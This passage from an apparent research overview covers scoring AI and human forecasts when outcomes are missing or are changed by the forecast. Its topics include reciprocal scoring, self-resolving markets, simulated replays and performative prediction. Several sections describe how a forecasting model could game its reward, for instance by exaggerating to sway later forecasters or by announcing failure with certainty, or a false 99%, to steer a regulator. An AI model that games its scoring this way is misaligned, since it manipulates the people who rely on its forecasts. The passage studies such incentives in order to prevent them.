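Karger and colleagues use a simpler method. They divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person for how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be accurate should submit their best estimate of the truth.

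The groups could also agree on a lazy answer. If three forecasters have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, all three could say zero, and none would gain by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues show that this can't happen in their model if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and everyone believes that careful research would lead them all to the same answer.

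The method also penalises forecasters for using evidence that others don't have. To score well, a forecaster who finds an important article in an uncommon language should ignore it if the other group won't see it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Such groups help with obscure facts, but not with an inference that no person in the other group would make.

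They tested the method on 1,284 people, who predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for predicting the outcomes accurately, and a second group could win $100 for coming close to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people chosen at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), and both did better than the control group, whose median was −0.34.

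Scoring against outcomes did significantly better on a second accuracy measure, based on five percentiles of each forecast. But a forecaster gets the best expected score on this measure by putting all five percentiles at the same value, so it is a poor test of whether forecasters report their uncertainty honestly. A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody's reward depends on an outcome.

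In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters did predict each other's answers. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The ranking may still be sound, but the teams' agreement is weak evidence for it because their forecasts of total deaths were so far off.

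Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where a shared mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that gives people a reason to reveal private evidence. Forecasters report one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If that forecast is r, someone who moved the market from a to q earns

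r log(q/a) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − a))

A forecaster who moves the market from 0.40 to 0.50 earns 0.061 if the last forecast is 0.60 and loses 0.020 if it is 0.40. A forecaster with new evidence should use it, because later forecasters will see the resulting report and take it into account.

This also creates an incentive to mislead later forecasters. Two forecasters who agree on 90% earn more than two who agree on 50%, so a forecaster could gain by exaggerating to pull the last forecast towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore score people only against a forecast made at least k reports later, and pay the last k people a flat fee. The evidence that arrives in between weakens the effect of an exaggeration.

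The necessary delay depends on how informative each person's evidence is. If everyone has a clue that is right 80% of the time, the formula guarantees that 21 further forecasters are enough to limit the distortion to one percentage point. If the clues are right 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires about 150.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if k is large enough. They assume that everyone reasons perfectly from the same prior beliefs and that people's clues are independent once the true answer is fixed. Models that have read the same news don't have clues that are independent in this way, so 150 of them might add little more evidence than one.

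The paper doesn't test the market in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a related case from 2019, when researchers settled markets on scientific replications at their final prices because the replications were taking too long. The markets had predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid based on real outcomes, so the case provides little evidence about markets where everyone knows there will be no real outcome.

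### Why these methods bring back the human limit

If the reference forecasters are people, the model earns its reward by predicting their judgments, as in Hubinger's proposal to predict a judge's final belief. Any bias those people share then limits the model's accuracy, as it does when the model trains on crowd probabilities. In a self-resolving market, the model could report its own forecast and persuade the people who forecast after it, but only if they trusted its forecast more than their own judgment.

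If other models serve as the reference, human ability no longer limits the scoring, but the forecasts are not checked against real outcomes. Two copies of a model will often agree because they had the same training. A supervisor could choose a different model with a good record on resolved questions and give it more evidence than the model being trained. This is much like using a later forecast as a label, and it still would not correct any error the two models share. Peer scoring is therefore better suited to motivating human forecasters than to training a model that may already forecast better than they do.

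### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulation, the supervisor can create the missing outcome by replaying events with one change. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer players build rival civilizations. They stopped each game at turn 60 and had models read a report on its state and forecast what would happen next. For a causal question, they copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and resumed play.

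This lets the supervisor score three kinds of forecast separately. P(Y) is the ordinary probability of an event Y. P(Y | X) is its probability in games where X happens naturally, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability when someone forces X to happen. In the mask example, P(Y | X) was 58%, but P(Y | do(X)) was 40%, the average of 70% and 10%.

In one check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" condition that changed nothing. The score worsened to 0.360 when the condition changed the government, so the "if" wording itself doesn't seem to have caused the worse score. Lee, Merrill and Karger describe these early experiments as demonstrations, not a full test.

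A larger study under the same name, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), replayed each saved position 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true probability with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so the researchers could measure (q − p)² with almost no luck involved. For an event with a 1% chance, the standard error is 0.3 points, so one simulated question is enough to distinguish a correct forecast of 1% from a forecast of 2%, which would take thousands of questions about real events.

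They tested 24 models on the game Freeciv, the city simulator Micropolis and the epidemic simulator Starsim. The table compares the models with simple baselines taken from other simulated worlds.

| Questions | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City events with a 5–95% chance | Average probability in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City events with a chance of up to 5% | Average probability in other cities | 16 of 24 |
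| Freeciv events with a 5–95% chance | Average probability in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv events, given a new fact | Average probability, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemics with a vaccine | Growth in other epidemics, ignoring the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

The baselines had an advantage, because the models never saw the results from other worlds. The models also ran at the lowest reasoning setting where possible, and the reports left out part of the simulator's state, so some of the error was unavoidable. Even so, the models clearly overestimated the probability of rare city events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, when the true average probability was 1.5%.

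On the conditional questions in Freeciv, each model made a forecast and then received one true fact about the turns that followed. When the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount so often that, on average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

### Whether skill in simulations transfers

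Some faults appear in forecasts of both simulated and real events. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but in Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead did so 56% of the time. Lee, Merrill and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

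Model rankings in the simulations correlate at 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard for AI forecasters, but at 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of the agreement may reflect the models' general ability. After the researchers adjusted for it, the correlations were 0.59 and −0.25, and neither differed significantly from zero.

None of this shows that training in a simulation improves real forecasts. Lee, Merrill and colleagues say that remains to be tested. A model could learn Freeciv's rules without learning anything about causes in general. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, while people adapt. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same game, points out that models can do well by extrapolating trends but fail when they are too confident that the trends will last.

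A supervisor could test whether training on simulated interventions helps a model forecast the effects of real ones. One copy of the model would train on simulated interventions and another on the same number of ordinary real questions. Both would then forecast the results of randomised trials, such as drug trials with unpublished results. These results resolve real causal questions because researchers assign the treatment at random. But the trials cover a narrow range of subjects, and success on drug trials might not carry over to wars or elections.

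### When the forecast changes the event

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption. The assumption fails in the earlier example of a forecast that sets off a bank run.

Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8q when a forecaster announces a probability of q. An announcement of 0.5 is accurate, because the chance of failure is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows what happens after other announcements.

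| Announced probability | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast gets the worst expected score. Announcing 0 or 1 is wrong by 10 percentage points, but it makes the outcome much more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. The score also gives no credit for the bank surviving. If the bank were slightly weaker, with a failure probability of 0.12 + 0.8q, announcing certain failure would score 0.08, better than the 0.12 for announcing certain survival, so the reward would favour the announcement that almost guarantees the collapse.

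Smaller effects also distort forecasts. Suppose the failure probability is 0.64 + 0.2q, where q is the announced forecast, so the announcement can move the probability by at most 20 points. The accurate forecast is 0.80, with an expected Brier score of 0.160. Announcing 0.90 raises the failure probability to 0.82 and improves the expected score to 0.154.

### What a better scoring rule can do

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after it is announced. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are events for which an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0% or 100%.

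For yes-or-no questions where there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. These rules are impractical because they penalise errors very unevenly. To keep the error below one percentage point in the first bank example, their rule would have to penalise a small error near 67% about 800 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

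*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

Another approach is to change the training so that the model adjusts its forecast as if the chance of failure were fixed. In the bank example, when the announced forecast is 0.90, similar banks fail 82% of the time, so training moves the forecast to 0.82. At 0.82 the failure rate is about 76%, and the forecast keeps falling until it settles at 0.50. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

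Some events have several fixed points. In another bank example from the paper, a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would be accurate once announced. A model that repeatedly adjusts its forecast ends at 10% if it starts at 55%, and at 90% if it starts at 65%. Both final forecasts are honest, but announcing 90% leaves the bank very likely to fail.

Other events have no fixed point, meaning that no forecast stays accurate once people respond to it. Suppose the risk of an epidemic is 60% if a health agency does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the agency acts whenever the forecast is 30% or more. Any forecast below 30% is too low because the agency does nothing, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high because the agency acts. The useful answer is the pair of conditional probabilities, 60% without action and 5% with it.

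### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

Stuart Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, a system that earns a reward only for forecasts that nobody sees until the outcome is known. A random draw picks which forecasts to hide, say one in a hundred. The supervisor scores those forecasts and uses the rest without scoring them. Since a hidden forecast can't affect the event, the model does best by reporting how likely the event is if nobody reads its answer.

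That may not be the probability the supervisor needs. Suppose the bank in the first example has a 20% chance of failing if there is no announcement. The model should forecast 0.20, but publishing that figure raises the actual chance to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 26%. The method removes the reward for influencing events, but it doesn't make the published forecast accurate.

Scoring only the hidden forecasts also requires many questions. If the supervisor hides one forecast in a hundred, getting 780 scored forecasts takes about 78,000 questions. The supervisor can hide a larger share of the forecasts on unimportant questions, but the model must not be able to tell which ones will be hidden.

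Training on past events has much the same benefit, because a forecast made today can't change what happened last year. The risk arises mainly when a supervisor trains a model on live questions using forecasts that people have acted on. The supervisor can avoid it by leaving influential forecasts out of the training data, but the model then gets no direct practice at predicting how people respond to its forecasts.

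### Competing conditional forecasts

When people use forecasts to choose between actions, a forecaster can also improve its score by steering the choice. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if a regulator lends to it and a 95% chance if the regulator does nothing. Honest forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.21 for lending and 0.0475 for doing nothing, where lower is better. A model can therefore improve its expected score by forecasting a 99% chance of failure even with a loan. The regulator then does nothing, so the false forecast about the loan is never scored.

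Rubi Hudson proposes having two forecasters compete. Each gives a probability for every possible action, and its reward is the amount by which its score beats the other's on the action the regulator takes. Suppose one forecaster falsely gives 99% for lending and the other honestly gives 30%. The regulator can still act on the higher forecast and lend, but the false forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.69, compared with 0.21 for the honest one (lower is better). When both forecasters are honest, each earns zero whichever action the regulator takes, so neither gains by steering the choice towards a more predictable outcome.

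The method can also cover public announcements by treating each possible announcement as an action. Both models would estimate the bank's chance of failure after announcements of 10%, 50% and so on. The supervisor would then choose which to publish, and could pick the safest if several would be accurate.

The competing forecasters need the same information and must not cooperate. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake about lending, and then neither would expose it. Forecasts for actions that the regulator never takes also remain untested, so a model could get them badly wrong without losing any reward.

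### Limiting who sees a forecast

The supervisor can also reduce a forecast's influence by showing it to fewer people. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. If keeping the bank forecast private reduces the influence from 0.8 to 0.08, the gap can be at most four percentage points.

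Restricting access works best when the people who see the forecast can't do much about the event, as with researchers who are only testing the model. A bank regulator who sees the forecast may step in, and depositors may notice, so even an unpublished forecast can change the event. Secrecy also lets the few people with access trade on the forecast, and it keeps outsiders from checking the model's record until later.

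A supervisor can combine these methods according to how much a forecast can influence events. Ordinary outcome scoring is enough for a private forecast about the weather. For a public forecast about a bank, the supervisor should ask for the probability that the bank fails under each response the regulator might make, and keep the published figure out of the training data.
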